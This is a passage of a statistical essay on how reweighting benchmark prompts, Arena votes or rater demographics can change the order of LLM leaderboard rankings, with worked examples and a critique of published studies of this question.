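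With two strata, the break-even point can be calculated from the gap between the models in each stratum. In the routine-and-hard example, A led by 4 points on routine requests and trailed by 20 on hard ones, so the two models tie when hard requests make up 4 ÷ (4 + 20), or one sixth, of the total. Hard requests were half of the test set but only a tenth of the log, so reweighting the scores to match the log moves A from behind to ahead. If the scores within each stratum are accurate, someone choosing between these models needs to know only whether the share of hard requests is above or below one sixth.

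This protection applies only to weights that are constant within each stratum, so a model that leads on coding overall could still lose to a rival on the coding requests that users send. It also requires the true gaps to be positive, which sample results may not show. Suppose A is truly 2 points better in each of ten strata, with 100 prompts in each, and the models' results differ on a fifth of the prompts. A will be strictly ahead in all ten samples only about 1% of the time. So an apparent weakness in one or two strata is weak evidence that the models have different strengths.

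### How this differs from Simpson's paradox

Reversals of this kind resemble Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group disappears or reverses in the combined data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) gives an example from Simpson's 1951 paper. A treatment has a higher recovery rate than the control among men (61% against 57%) and among women (44% against 40%), but both overall rates are 50%. The advantage disappears because women recover less often and make up 27 of the 40 treated patients but only 5 of the 12 untreated patients.

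Simpson's paradox and ranking changes from reweighting both arise because an overall average depends on each group's share. In Simpson's example, the treated and untreated averages use different shares. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reversal cannot occur when both averages use the same shares. An ordinary benchmark meets that condition because every model answers the same prompts, and reweighting preserves it by changing the shares equally for both models. Reweighting can therefore reverse the order only when each model leads in at least one group, whereas Simpson's reversal is surprising because one side leads in every group.

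A true Simpson's paradox can occur when models answer different prompts. Suppose A scores 90% on easy prompts and 50% on hard ones, and B scores 5 points lower on both. If 30% of A's prompts are easy but 70% of B's are, A averages 62% and B averages 73%. Weighting both models' results to the same mix of easy and hard prompts restores A's 5-point lead, whatever that mix is.

### A 2-point lead on 1,000 prompts

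Suppose A scores 72% and B scores 70% on the same 1,000 prompts. A alone succeeds on 110 prompts and B alone on 90, so their results differ on 20% of the prompts. The standard deviation of d, the difference between A's and B's scores on each prompt, is the square root of 0.20 − 0.02², or about 0.447.

If the standard deviation of the weights equals their mean, the lead disappears when

correlation = −0.02 ÷ (1 × 0.447) ≈ −0.045.

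Weights of 0 for half of the prompts and 2 for the other half have this spread. If A's and B's wins divided evenly between the halves, the half with weight 2 would contain 55 prompts that only A gets right and 45 that only B gets right. For a tie, it would have to contain 50 of each, which would give the prompts that only B gets right an average weight 22% higher than those that only A gets right.

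The table shows how this changes with the spread of the weights. The 8-point lead also depends on the assumption that the models' results differ on 20% of prompts.

| Standard deviation of weights ÷ mean | Correlation that erases a 2-point lead | Correlation that erases an 8-point lead | Effective sample size | Standard error of the weighted gap, 2-point case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.090 | −0.364 | 800 | 1.6 points |
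| 1 | −0.045 | −0.182 | 500 | 2.0 points |
| 2 | −0.022 | −0.091 | 200 | 3.2 points |

A correlation of −0.045 is small enough to arise by chance. Meng shows that, under simple random sampling from a population of N units, the average squared correlation between selection and value is 1/(N − 1). The same result holds when weights are assigned at random to 1,000 prompts, so the typical correlation is about 0.032 in either direction. Weights unrelated to the models would therefore erase A's lead about 8% of the time.

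Even with correct weights, the order of the models would be uncertain. Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of 1,000 ÷ (1 + 1²), or 500, so the standard error of the weighted gap is about 0.447 ÷ √500, or 2 points. If weighting put B ahead by 1 point, the 95% interval would run from a 5-point lead for B to a 3-point lead for A. The unweighted comparison was also inconclusive, with an interval from a 0.8-point lead for B to a 4.8-point lead for A.

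B's weighted lead would have to be about 4 points to be statistically significant, which requires a correlation of about −0.13. A 2-point weighted lead would need about 3,800 prompts, with equally uneven weights, to reach significance. Meng also gives a version of the formula for weighted averages. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) uses it to describe the same trade-off in opinion surveys, where weighting improves accuracy only if it reduces selection bias enough to outweigh the loss of effective sample size.

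### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

All of these calculations use d, the difference between the two models' scores on each prompt. Leaderboards often show a separate margin of error for each model, and readers check whether the two intervals overlap. That check doesn't account for the fact that both models were tested on the same prompts.

In the example, each model's score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of 2.0 points, but the paired standard error is 1.4 because both models succeed or both fail on 80% of the prompts. Checking whether the two 95% intervals overlap is stricter still, since they separate only when the lead exceeds about 5.6 points, while the paired comparison needs a lead of 2.8. With the uneven weights above, these thresholds rise to about 8 and 4 points.

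Zhang and colleagues also derive a version of their LACE method for the paired gap. They note that it can be more efficient than subtracting two separately estimated scores, though they did not test it.

### Why first place is easier to overturn than the broad order

To keep first place after reweighting, a model has to stay ahead of every rival. Suppose ten rivals each trail model A by 2 points, and every pair of models gets different results on about a fifth of the prompts. With random weights as uneven as those above, at least one rival would catch up with A about a third of the time, compared with 8% if A had only one rival.

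The order of a long list of models is more stable than the order of two models with close scores, because most pairs in the list are far apart. Researchers often measure this stability with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. Tau can therefore be as high as 0.95 even when reweighting changes which model ranks first.

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) reports an example from the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a 2024 leaderboard that ranked 4,576 models by their average score on six benchmarks. Removing one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, moved the top model to fourth, even though nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten and about 97% of all pairs of models kept their order (Kendall's tau of 0.946).

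They also drew 10,000 sets of random weights for the six benchmarks. The leader changed in 38% of the draws, and 23 different models reached first place. As the covariance formula predicts, the leader changed more often when the weights were more spread out. It changed in 12% of draws from distributions with a standard deviation of about 0.3 times the mean, and in 63% when the standard deviation was about 1.8 times the mean. The original leader ranked only 441st on MATH, one of the six benchmarks, so it was vulnerable to any weights that favoured mathematics.

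These weights apply to whole benchmarks rather than prompts, and they don't represent any user's mix of requests. The 38% therefore measures how fragile the top position was, but it is weak evidence of how often weights based on real usage would have changed which model came first.

*Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) measures how far models change their register when prompted, and it tested different weights on the parts of its score. The top four models were the same under every scoring rule tried, but the order of the first three depended on the weights. DeepSeek-V3.2 came first under the published rule, and Gemma-3-27B came first when only one component was counted.

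Rankings were steadier in *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on investment-banking work. Tripling the weight of one category of grading criteria at a time changed the ranking only by swapping the third and fourth models. Uneven weights evidently do not overturn every ranking, although these weights also applied to grading criteria rather than prompts.

### Leaderboards built from votes

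On Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, any two models face each other on only a small part of the prompts, so most prompts have no value of d for a given pair. To rank the models, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a single strength, s. The probability that A beats B is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(s of B − s of A)).

Equal strengths give each model a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 gives the stronger model 73%. The software chooses the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. An analyst can give each vote a weight by multiplying its contribution to this calculation. At the solution, every model satisfies

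sum of w × (result − predicted chance of winning) = 0,

where the sum runs over the model's votes and the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In other words, each model's weighted number of wins matches the number that the fitted strengths predict.

Suppose voters have never compared A and B directly, but have compared each with model C 100 times, half on coding and half on writing. The table sets C's strength to zero.

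| | Coding votes won against C | Writing votes won against C | Strength with equal weights | Strength with 20% coding and 80% writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 1.39 | 1.05 |
| Model B | 35 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 1.10 | 1.27 |

With equal weights, A beats C 80% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. A's strength relative to C is the logarithm of 80 ÷ 20. Reweighting lowers A's win rate against C to 74% and raises B's to 78%, which puts B ahead. The predicted chance of A beating B falls from 57% to 45%, although nobody has compared them directly.

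Chiang and colleagues used inverse-probability weights to correct for uneven sampling of model pairs. Arena shows some pairs more often than others to reduce the number of votes it needs, and dividing each vote's weight by its pair's probability of appearing makes every pair count equally. These weights don't correct the mix of prompts, which is whatever users submitted. To correct both, an analyst would multiply each vote's pair weight by its prompt's density ratio, then rescale the weights within each pair so that the pairs still count equally. Without the rescaling, reducing the weight of coding prompts would also reduce the influence of any pair compared mostly on coding prompts.

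When all pairs count equally, reweighted votes behave much like reweighted scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that fitting one strength per option to votes from people with differing preferences ranks the options by Borda count, which is essentially their average win rate against all the others. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, extend the result to the fitted strengths, which solve equations in the average win rates. Here, A and B swap ranks when reweighting reverses the order of their average win rates. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) points out that when some pairs never meet, ranking by fitted strength can differ from ranking by average win rate, even if the Bradley-Terry model is correct.

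Votes also differ in their influence. If the fitted model gives A a 95% chance of beating a weak opponent, a win adds 0.05 to the sum above and a loss subtracts 0.95, so one loss offsets 19 wins. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that giving zero weight to two of 57,477 votes in historical Arena data swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both votes, the version that had been second lost to a model ranked below 40th.

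Huang and colleagues found these votes by estimating how much each one affects the gap between two strengths, removing the most influential, and refitting the model. For small changes in the weights, this influence corresponds to d in the covariance condition. Because they chose which votes to remove by their effect on the gap, their result shows that the top two models were nearly tied, but not that a realistic change in the prompt mix would have swapped them. In the same study, the ranking from experts' votes on MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions, was much more robust. Changing the leader there required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

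Giving each model a single strength score can also hide how much a ranking depends on the mix of users or tasks. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, constructs two populations that produce identical win rates between six models, and so the same Bradley-Terry ranking, from a in first place to f in last. In the first population, 60% of users rank the models in that order and 40% rank them in reverse. If reweighting gives the users with the reverse ranking more than half the total weight, the leaderboard reverses and f comes first.

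The other population has ten equally common types of user, and every type ranks f fourth of the six models. Model f therefore beats two of its five rivals for every type, and its average win rate is 40% however an analyst weights the types. The average over all six models is always 50%, so some other model must be ahead of f. Haghtalab and colleagues note that such types can represent tasks as well as people. The overall win rates are the same in both populations, so an analyst can distinguish the populations only with a record of which user or kind of prompt produced each vote.

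## Do rankings change when real leaderboards are reweighted?

Several research teams have reweighted public leaderboards or ranked models on selected parts of them, and all found that the rankings changed. Some weights were random, some followed a particular mix of subjects, and some included only votes on one topic or from one user. Small samples also change rankings by chance, so a change in rank is evidence of different strengths only if it is larger than noise would produce.

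### Random weights measure sampling noise

In 2024, Ailem and colleagues reweighted four benchmarks. ANLI tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, HellaSwag tests whether it can pick the most likely continuation of a description, CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and CNN/Daily Mail tests how well it summarizes news articles. On each benchmark, the researchers tested 8 to 14 models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, with 1,005 to 1,221 prompts.

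In one experiment, researchers drew 100,000 sets of random prompt weights, with every possible set equally likely. A model's score could change by up to 10% on three benchmarks and up to 3% on a fourth, CNN/Daily Mail. The top two models on ANLI swapped places in about half of the draws, while swaps on CNN/Daily Mail occurred in less than 0.01%.

Ailem and colleagues describe this as a survey of all possible weightings. Statisticians use the same calculation, under the name Bayesian bootstrap, to estimate sampling error. Every prompt has the same average weight, so the weighted scores centre on the plain average. With n prompts, their standard deviation around it is

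(standard deviation of the model's scores) ÷ √(n + 1).

The ordinary standard error is almost identical, with √n in place of √(n + 1). For a model that gets half of ANLI's 1,200 prompts right, the formula gives a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. The most extreme of 100,000 draws usually fall about 4.4 standard deviations from the centre, so noise alone would spread this model's scores over about 13 points. For a model with 80% accuracy, the spread would be about 10 points. The changes that Ailem and colleagues report are therefore about as large as one would expect from benchmarks of this size. Like Xu and colleagues' resampling of tasks, the experiment shows how precisely one can rank the models with these prompts.

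The swaps on ANLI mean that its top two models were practically tied on these 1,200 prompts, but they do not show whether a real mix of requests would separate the two. Under the covariance condition, the effect of reweighting depends on how strongly the weights correlate with the gap between the models. Random weights correlate with it only by chance, but real usage can favour whole topics on which one model is better. For the same reason, the order on CNN/Daily Mail could change with a different mix of topics, even though it was stable under random weights.

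### Weights that keep each cluster's share

Ailem and colleagues also tried weights that were not random. They grouped prompts into clusters on which the same models tended to succeed, and chose the most central prompt of each cluster as its representative. One scheme then gave each prompt the weight

(its distance from the representative ÷ the sum of these distances in its cluster) × (the cluster's share of the benchmark).

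The first factor sums to 1 within a cluster, so the cluster's total weight is its original share of the benchmark. If 70% of the prompts are in one cluster, that cluster still determines 70% of the score. The scheme only moves weight from typical prompts to unusual ones within a cluster, so it can't correct the over-representation of a whole group. A second scheme used inverse distances, which favour typical prompts, but it also preserves the clusters' shares. Lin and Lin's density weights, by contrast, reduce the share of a crowded group.

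A third scheme kept only the representatives. This does change the shares, because every cluster then counts equally, but it leaves only one prompt per cluster. Across the three schemes, models moved by up to five places. Ailem and colleagues did not give margins of error for these moves, and those under the third scheme could easily be noise.

The clusters also don't clearly correspond to anything in a request log, so a company would have to run all the models on its users' requests to find out how common each cluster is. Matching prompts by their text might not work instead, because prompts with similar wording had clearly similar results only on CNN/Daily Mail. On ANLI, the results were related to annotators' explanations of why a model had made a mistake, but not to the wording of the prompts.

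In another experiment, Ailem and colleagues built up each benchmark by repeatedly adding the prompt farthest from those already chosen. On ANLI, every model scored about 50% on the first 400 prompts, so the most varied third of the benchmark hardly separated the models. When they added prompts at random instead, the scores stayed close to those on the full benchmark.

### The same models under four mixes of subjects

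*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025, revised 2026) addresses a question closer to the one a user would ask. It introduces BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks. A small language model labelled each question by subject and required skill, and its subject labels were right 87% of the time on a validation set.

BenchHub tested 15 open models on about 33,000 English and 21,500 Korean questions. From these, it drew 100 sets of 1,000 questions in each of four ways: at random, stratified by subject, with the subject shares of Chatbot Arena, and with those of MixEval, a mixture of benchmarks meant to match real users' queries. Drawing more questions on a subject has the same average effect as giving that subject more weight, so this is post-stratification by resampling.

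A model's average score varied by 3.4 points across the four mixes in English and by 5.0 points in Korean. The largest variation for any model was 5.0 points in English and 7.3 in Korean. The table gives the English scores of six models, with each model's rank among the 15 in brackets.

| Model | Random | Stratified | Arena mix | MixEval mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 73.4 (1) | 70.4 (1) | 72.7 (2) | 72.0 (1) |
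| Qwen3-30B | 72.6 (2) | 69.3 (2) | 74.4 (1) | 70.7 (2) |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.3 (3) | 64.2 (3) | 67.2 (4) | 66.0 (5) |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.4 (4) | 63.8 (5) | 66.8 (5) | 66.7 (3) |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 67.3 (5) | 64.0 (4) | 67.8 (3) | 65.3 (6) |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 66.2 (joint 7) | 62.9 (7) | 65.8 (joint 6) | 66.1 (4) |

The overall order barely changes. No model moves by more than three places, and the bottom five are in the same order under every mix. Only 4 of the 105 pairs of models swap between the random and Arena mixes, but one of those pairs is the top two. In Korean, no model moves by more than two places and Qwen3-Next-80B is always first.

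The scores by subject explain why the English leader is vulnerable.

| Subject (English) | Qwen3-Next-80B | Qwen3-30B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art and sports | 66.2 | 61.0 | 5.2 |
| Culture | 69.8 | 64.7 | 5.1 |
| Social intelligence | 57.7 | 53.2 | 4.5 |
| Humanities and social science | 72.3 | 69.8 | 2.5 |
| Science | 81.6 | 82.9 | −1.3 |
| Technology | 75.1 | 84.7 | −9.6 |

If all of a user's requests were about technology or the humanities and social science, the two models would tie when about a fifth were about technology. Humanities and social science make up 25.5% of prompts on Chatbot Arena but more than half of those in MixEval. Both mixes are meant to reflect what people ask, but a different model ranks first under each.

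Even the subject labels are too coarse here. Qwen3-30B's advantage in technology seems to come mainly from questions labelled AI, where it leads 87.5% to 51.8%. It trails slightly on coding questions, 82.9% to 84.2%. A software company that gave technology more weight to match its requests for code would therefore favor Qwen3-30B for a strength that has little to do with code.

*What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (2026) suggests a simple check for whether reweighting could change a ranking. It compares methods for finding the causes of faults in software built from many small services. When a method's overall lead was larger than the spread of that lead across subsystems, it was ahead on every subsystem. Most smaller leads reversed on at least one. BenchHub's results fit this pattern. In English, the leader's 0.8-point lead on the random mix is far smaller than the 5.8-point standard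 deviation of that lead across subjects. In Korean, Qwen3-Next-80B leads Qwen3-32B by 3.5 points, about the same as the standard deviation, and trails on only one subject, by 0.7 points.

### Why a significant difference can be small

BenchHub also tested whether each model's ranks differed between pairs of mixes. After correcting for the number of tests, it found significant differences in 53.3% of the English comparisons and 54.4% of the Korean ones. These percentages make the changes seem much larger than they look in the table of scores.

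Each test compared 100 ranks from one mix with 100 ranks from another. With that many draws, a shift of about 0.4 standard deviations is enough for significance at the 1% level. If a model's rank typically varies by one place from draw to draw, this is a shift of 0.4 places. With 10,000 draws from each mix, a shift of 0.04 places would be significant, even though the models, questions and mixes were the same. Because the researchers choose the number of draws, the test shows that the mixes have some effect on a model's rank but not that the effect is large.

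A single test of 1,000 questions would also be much noisier than these averages. If the top two English models' results differ on a quarter of the questions, the standard error of their gap on one set is about 1.6 points, and Qwen3-30B would come out ahead in about 3 of 10 random sets with no change in the mix. Averaging over 100 sets reduces the standard error to about 0.16 points, so the swap under the Arena mix is real for this pool of questions. It is less certain that the swap would hold for new questions with the same subject mix, because every set came from the same pool.

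### Choosing a model for a legal chatbot

BenchHub also created weights for five imagined products and compared the resulting rankings with the stratified ones. For an English legal chatbot, it gave equal weight to the average scores on law questions, reasoning questions and questions with free-form answers. Qwen3-30B came first with 70.7, ahead of Qwen3-Next-80B with 69.8. The stratified ranking had these two in the opposite order.

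The published subject and skill scores suggest that legal knowledge did not cause this change. On law questions alone, Qwen3-Next-80B scores higher than Qwen3-30B, 66.8% to 63.8%, and Llama 3 70B, which came fifth in the legal ranking, scores highest of the 15 models at 67.7%. Qwen3-30B overtook Qwen3-Next-80B because it scores higher on reasoning questions, 74.4% to 68.2%, and these can be about any subject.

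The law scores are too noisy to settle the question. The evaluation used at most 150 questions per subcategory in each of five answer formats, so there were at most 750 law questions. If the two models' results differ on a quarter of them, the standard error of the gap is at least 1.8 points, and a 3-point lead could be due to chance.

First place also changed for an imagined Korean counselling service, where Qwen3-32B beat Qwen3-Next-80B by 68.4 to 67.8. It stayed the same for the other three products. In each case, the weights were based on a judgement about what the product needs rather than on measurements of the requests such a service receives. A company that disagreed with the equal weights for its legal chatbot could reasonably pick the other model.

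### Rankings on one topic

In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models, cast from April to July 2025 on Arena (then called LMArena). They used language models and clustering to sort the prompts into 400 narrow topics and 53 broader categories. About 30% of the prompts concerned software development or AI.

They then ranked the models by their win rates within each category and compared each ranking with the overall one. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for three categories, including home maintenance and applied engineering. It was lowest for data processing and analysis, at 0.60, followed by web front-end work at 0.70. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing.

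Some of this variation is noise. An average category has about 70 decisive votes per model, so the standard error of a win rate is about 6 points. If the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 12 points, this much noise would lower the correlation to about 0.9 even if the true order were the same in every category. Noise alone would lower it to 0.60 only if a category had about 10 decisive votes per model. So the low correlation for data processing is probably at least partly real, and the fact that several Claude models rise together also suggests this.

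The most striking case is minimax-m1, which ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, where its win rate was 82% (138 wins and 30 losses), with a margin of error of about 6 points. Jung and colleagues compared each model's win rate in each category with its win rate everywhere else, and for minimax-m1 in mathematics the difference was more than eight standard errors. With 53 models and 53 categories, there are about 2,800 such differences, and if none were real, the largest would usually be below four standard errors. The model's strength in mathematics is therefore real, although its exact rank also depends on noise in its rivals' scores.

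Part of that strength may come from how the model presents its answers. On mathematics prompts with a definite answer, minimax-m1 ranked fourth for correctness, as graded by two language models. When only one of two responses was correct, users preferred the correct one 74% of the time. When both were correct, users still picked a winner in 56% of cases.

A single-category ranking is also an extreme reweighting, because it gives that category all the weight. Most users would see a much smaller change. Suppose minimax-m1 wins 82% of votes on mathematics and 57% of the rest, while the overall leader wins 70% of both. Mathematics would then have to make up 52% of requests for minimax-m1 to catch up. Arena labeled about 6% of the votes in this dataset as mathematics.

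Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets users choose and weight categories and see the resulting ranking. Like the weights for BenchHub's imagined products, these weights express a user's priorities. They would be design weights for a deployment only if the user took them from a record of the deployment's requests.

The dataset also contains some odd prompts, but they are too rare to have much effect on the overall ranking. More than 1,000 prompts were just greetings, though users still chose a winner 79% of the time, and 205 asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". Together they make up less than 1% of the votes, so removing them would normally change a model's win rate by less than a percentage point.

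### Rankings for one language or one user

Splitting the votes more finely produces larger changes in rank, but also much more noise. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) fitted separate Bradley-Terry rankings by language and language family, using about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. They used inverse-probability weights to make all pairs of models count equally. Across language families, the ranks of the global top five models differed from their global ranks by 5 to 14 places on average. One of the five, Grok-4, ranked last in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew.

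Moondra and colleagues interpret this as strong disagreement between language groups. But some groups are tiny, since one of their main charts includes any group with at least 50 votes. Fifty votes spread over 52 models would give each model about two appearances, far too few to rank them.

The study also found that fitted strengths were much more spread out within language groups than within random groups of votes. Real agreement among speakers of a language would have this effect, but so would small samples, because a model with two votes can easily win or lose both. The comparison with random groups is good evidence of a language effect only if those groups were just as small. The study gives a reason to check a model in the language its users speak, but the average changes in rank it reports are probably overestimates.

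The same problem is more severe for individual users. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) used a 2023 dataset of Arena votes on 20 models to make a separate ranking for each user who had cast at least 25 votes, which was 115 of 13,383 users. Each ranking gives all the weight to one person's votes.

Gârbacea and colleagues ranked the models with two methods. Elo, a rating system from chess, starts all models at the same rating and adjusts the ratings after each vote. Bradley-Terry fits all of a user's votes at once. The average correlation between a personal ranking and the global one was 0.43 with Elo (95% interval 0.39 to 0.48) and 0.04 with Bradley-Terry (−0.01 to 0.10). They conclude that aggregate rankings fail to capture most users' preferences.

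The small number of votes per user makes this conclusion doubtful. Users averaged 59 different prompts each. If each prompt produced one vote between two of the 20 models, a model received about six votes from a typical user, and the standard error of its win rate was about 20 points. If every user had the same preferences and the models' true win rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, the expected correlation between a user's ranking and the global ranking would be about 0.6 for someone with 59 votes and 0.43 for someone with 25. Noise could therefore explain much of the difference between the average user's ranking and the global ranking under Elo.

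The two methods also used the same votes, so differences in taste cannot explain their different results. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences, but it may instead be more sensitive to noise. A model that has won all its votes has no finite best-fitting strength under Bradley-Terry, so it can jump to the top of a ranking after two or three wins. Elo moves each rating by at most 32 points per vote, which keeps rarely seen models near the middle.

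The published intervals do not settle this, because Gârbacea and colleagues obtained them by resampling users. They describe uncertainty about the average correlation across users, not the noise in each personal ranking. A better check would divide each user's votes at random into two halves and rank the models separately on each. If a user has stable personal preferences, the two rankings should agree with each other more than either agrees with a ranking from an equally small sample of other people's votes.

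The study does offer some evidence of real differences. A prediction model that used the topics and style of people's prompts estimated their personal Elo ratings with an average error 35% lower than a baseline that predicted the average rating for everyone. However, the team measured this on only 18 users and chose the prediction model's settings by its performance on those same users, which makes the improvement look larger than it would on new users.

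### Weighting people to match the census

The HUMAINE leaderboard weights its voters using known population shares. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK through Prolific, a company that finds research participants. Each participant chose a topic, talked to two anonymous models at once for at least three turns, then said which was better. The study covered 28 models.

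They recruited similar numbers from 22 demographic groups, then used census data to correct the balance. Their statistical model gives each AI model a baseline strength and an adjustment for each group of raters by age, ethnicity and politics. The population strength is

baseline strength + (1/√3) × (sum of census share × adjustment, over all groups).

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model after allowing for sampling noise. Many lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable.

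Preferences varied most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over, and in the UK it fell from second to tenth. Ranks within a group are noisier than overall ranks, so part of the 2.8-place difference is probably due to chance. But ranks moved much less in the ethnic and political groups, which had samples of similar size, and this suggests a good part of the age difference is real.

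These differences don't show how much the census weights changed the ranking. The paper's main results include only the weighted version, although Petrova and colleagues have released the data needed for a comparison. The formula gives some idea of the likely effect. Within each of age, ethnicity and politics, the adjustments add up to zero, so equal shares for all groups would leave the baseline strength unchanged, and the weights matter only to the extent that the census shares are unequal.

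Suppose the three age groups make up 28%, 32% and 40% of adults, and a model's adjustments are 0.3, 0 and −0.3. Weighting by age lowers its strength by (1/√3) × 0.036, or about 0.02. Its strength differs between the youngest and oldest raters by (1/√3) × 0.6, or about 0.35. A model can therefore rank very differently among young and old people even if the census weights for age hardly affect its overall position. Ethnic groups have much less equal shares, so weighting by ethnicity could matter more, but ranks also varied less between ethnic groups.

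HUMAINE's weights adjust for who votes, and they change the mix of prompts only if different groups ask about different things. Health was the most common topic in HUMAINE, at 12.9% of conversations, and technology made up 8.1%. On Arena, about 30% of prompts were about software or AI. Someone who wants to know which model is best for a company's requests would still have to reweight the topics to match those requests, even if the raters matched the census exactly.

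### No re-ranking from a deployment log

No published study appears to have estimated the density ratio q/p from deployment logs and used it to re-rank current models. BenchHub's Arena mix comes closest, since its target shares are based on prompts from real users. However, it matches those shares only by broad subject, and the questions it weights are still benchmark questions.

Other papers contain parts of the method. Zhang and colleagues did not test their deployment-weighted score, and *Importance Sampling is All You Need* reweights towards another benchmark rather than a log. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes how to remove questions until the rest match a target distribution of difficulty, but someone still has to supply that target.

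*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) uses a large collection of real prompts sent to a deployed model to examine how well models perform when users' prompts differ from the models' fine-tuning data. The distribution p in that paper describes training data, but reweighting a leaderboard requires the distribution of the benchmark's prompts.

The table compares the evidence on rankings. "Noise ruled out" means that the reported change is clearly larger than random error would produce.

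| Study | Weights used | Largest move | Did first place change? | Noise ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ailem and colleagues, random weights | Every set of weights equally likely | Scores changed by up to 10% | On ANLI, in about half the draws | No, the test measures noise |
| Ailem and colleagues, cluster schemes | Distance from a cluster's representative, or representatives only | 5 places | Unclear | No |
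| *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, English | Four mixes of subjects | 3 places | Yes, under the Arena mix | Yes, for this pool of questions |
| *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, Korean | Four mixes of subjects | 2 places | No | Yes for first place, for this pool of questions |
| *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, legal chatbot | Equal parts law, reasoning and free-form answers | 3 places | Yes, by 0.9 points | No |
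| Jung and colleagues | All weight on one topic category | At least 18 places (19th to 1st) | Yes, in mathematics | Yes for the model's strength in mathematics, not for its exact rank |
| Moondra and colleagues | All weight on one language family | At least 47 places (top five to 52nd) | Yes, in some families | No |
| Petrova and colleagues | Census shares of raters | 2.8 places on average between an age group and the overall ranking; effect of the weights themselves not reported | Yes among Americans aged 18 to 34; the overall leader had a 95.6% probability of being best | Largely for the overall leader, partly for the age differences |
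| Gârbacea and colleagues | All weight on one user's votes | Not given in places; average correlation with the global ranking 0.43 or 0.04 | Not reported | No |

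## Can the sampling probabilities of prompts be known?

A prompt has a known inclusion probability only if someone drew it at random from a list. A company can do this with its own request log, but the builders of public benchmarks rarely have such a list. Arena's operators know the probability that a given model answers a prompt because they assign models at random, but the prompts come from whoever visits the site, so their inclusion probabilities are unknown.

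### Arena knows the chances of its models

Chiang and colleagues (2024) treat each vote on the site as a random draw of two models. To estimate how often one model beats another, they divide each of its wins by the chance that the site would show that pair at that moment, add the results, and divide by the number of all votes on the site. This is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator with pairs of models as the units. If a pair had a 1 in 50 chance of appearing in each January vote and a 1 in 500 chance in each February vote, a win counts as 50 in January and 500 in February. The estimate is unbiased if the pair always has some chance of appearing and one model's true win rate against the other stays constant.

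Chiang and colleagues also proposed a rule that makes a pair more likely to appear the more one extra vote would narrow its margin of error. If two pairs have equally variable results, one with 100 votes would be about 31 times as likely to appear next as one with 1,000.

The site later published simpler rules. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025, a new model had a "sampling weight" of 5 until it had 3,000 votes, and 1 after that. Models in the overall top ten had a weight of 3. These weights work in the opposite direction to design weights, because a higher one makes a model appear more often. Suppose two models have a weight of 5, ten have 3 and forty have 1, so that the weights add up to 80. If the site picks models in proportion to these weights, each new model appears in about one battle in 8, and each ordinary model in about one in 40.

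Without a correction, the most frequently shown pairs of models would dominate the fitted strengths. In July 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the operators introduced an improved scheme that weights each battle in inverse proportion to how often its pair appears. The scheme uses observed frequencies, so it does not need a record of past sampling probabilities. It is post-stratification with pairs as the groups, each given an equal share. The operators warned that the weights would widen the confidence intervals and produce more ties. LMArena has since released its ranking code, including the weighting, as a package called Arena-Rank.

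Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (updated April 2026), states that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however the site sets its sampling probabilities. This claim is too strong, because some pairs of models can never meet. Every battle must include at least one publicly available model, so two unreleased models never face each other. A retired model also never faces one that arrives later. For such pairs, the ranking relies on the Bradley-Terry model being correct. The claim also concerns only the choice of models, not the mix of prompts.

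### The dispute over unequal sampling

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena favoured large companies. In the 5,800 battles they collected from January to March 2025, a single model appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles for both Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI and 3.3% for Reka. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the site.

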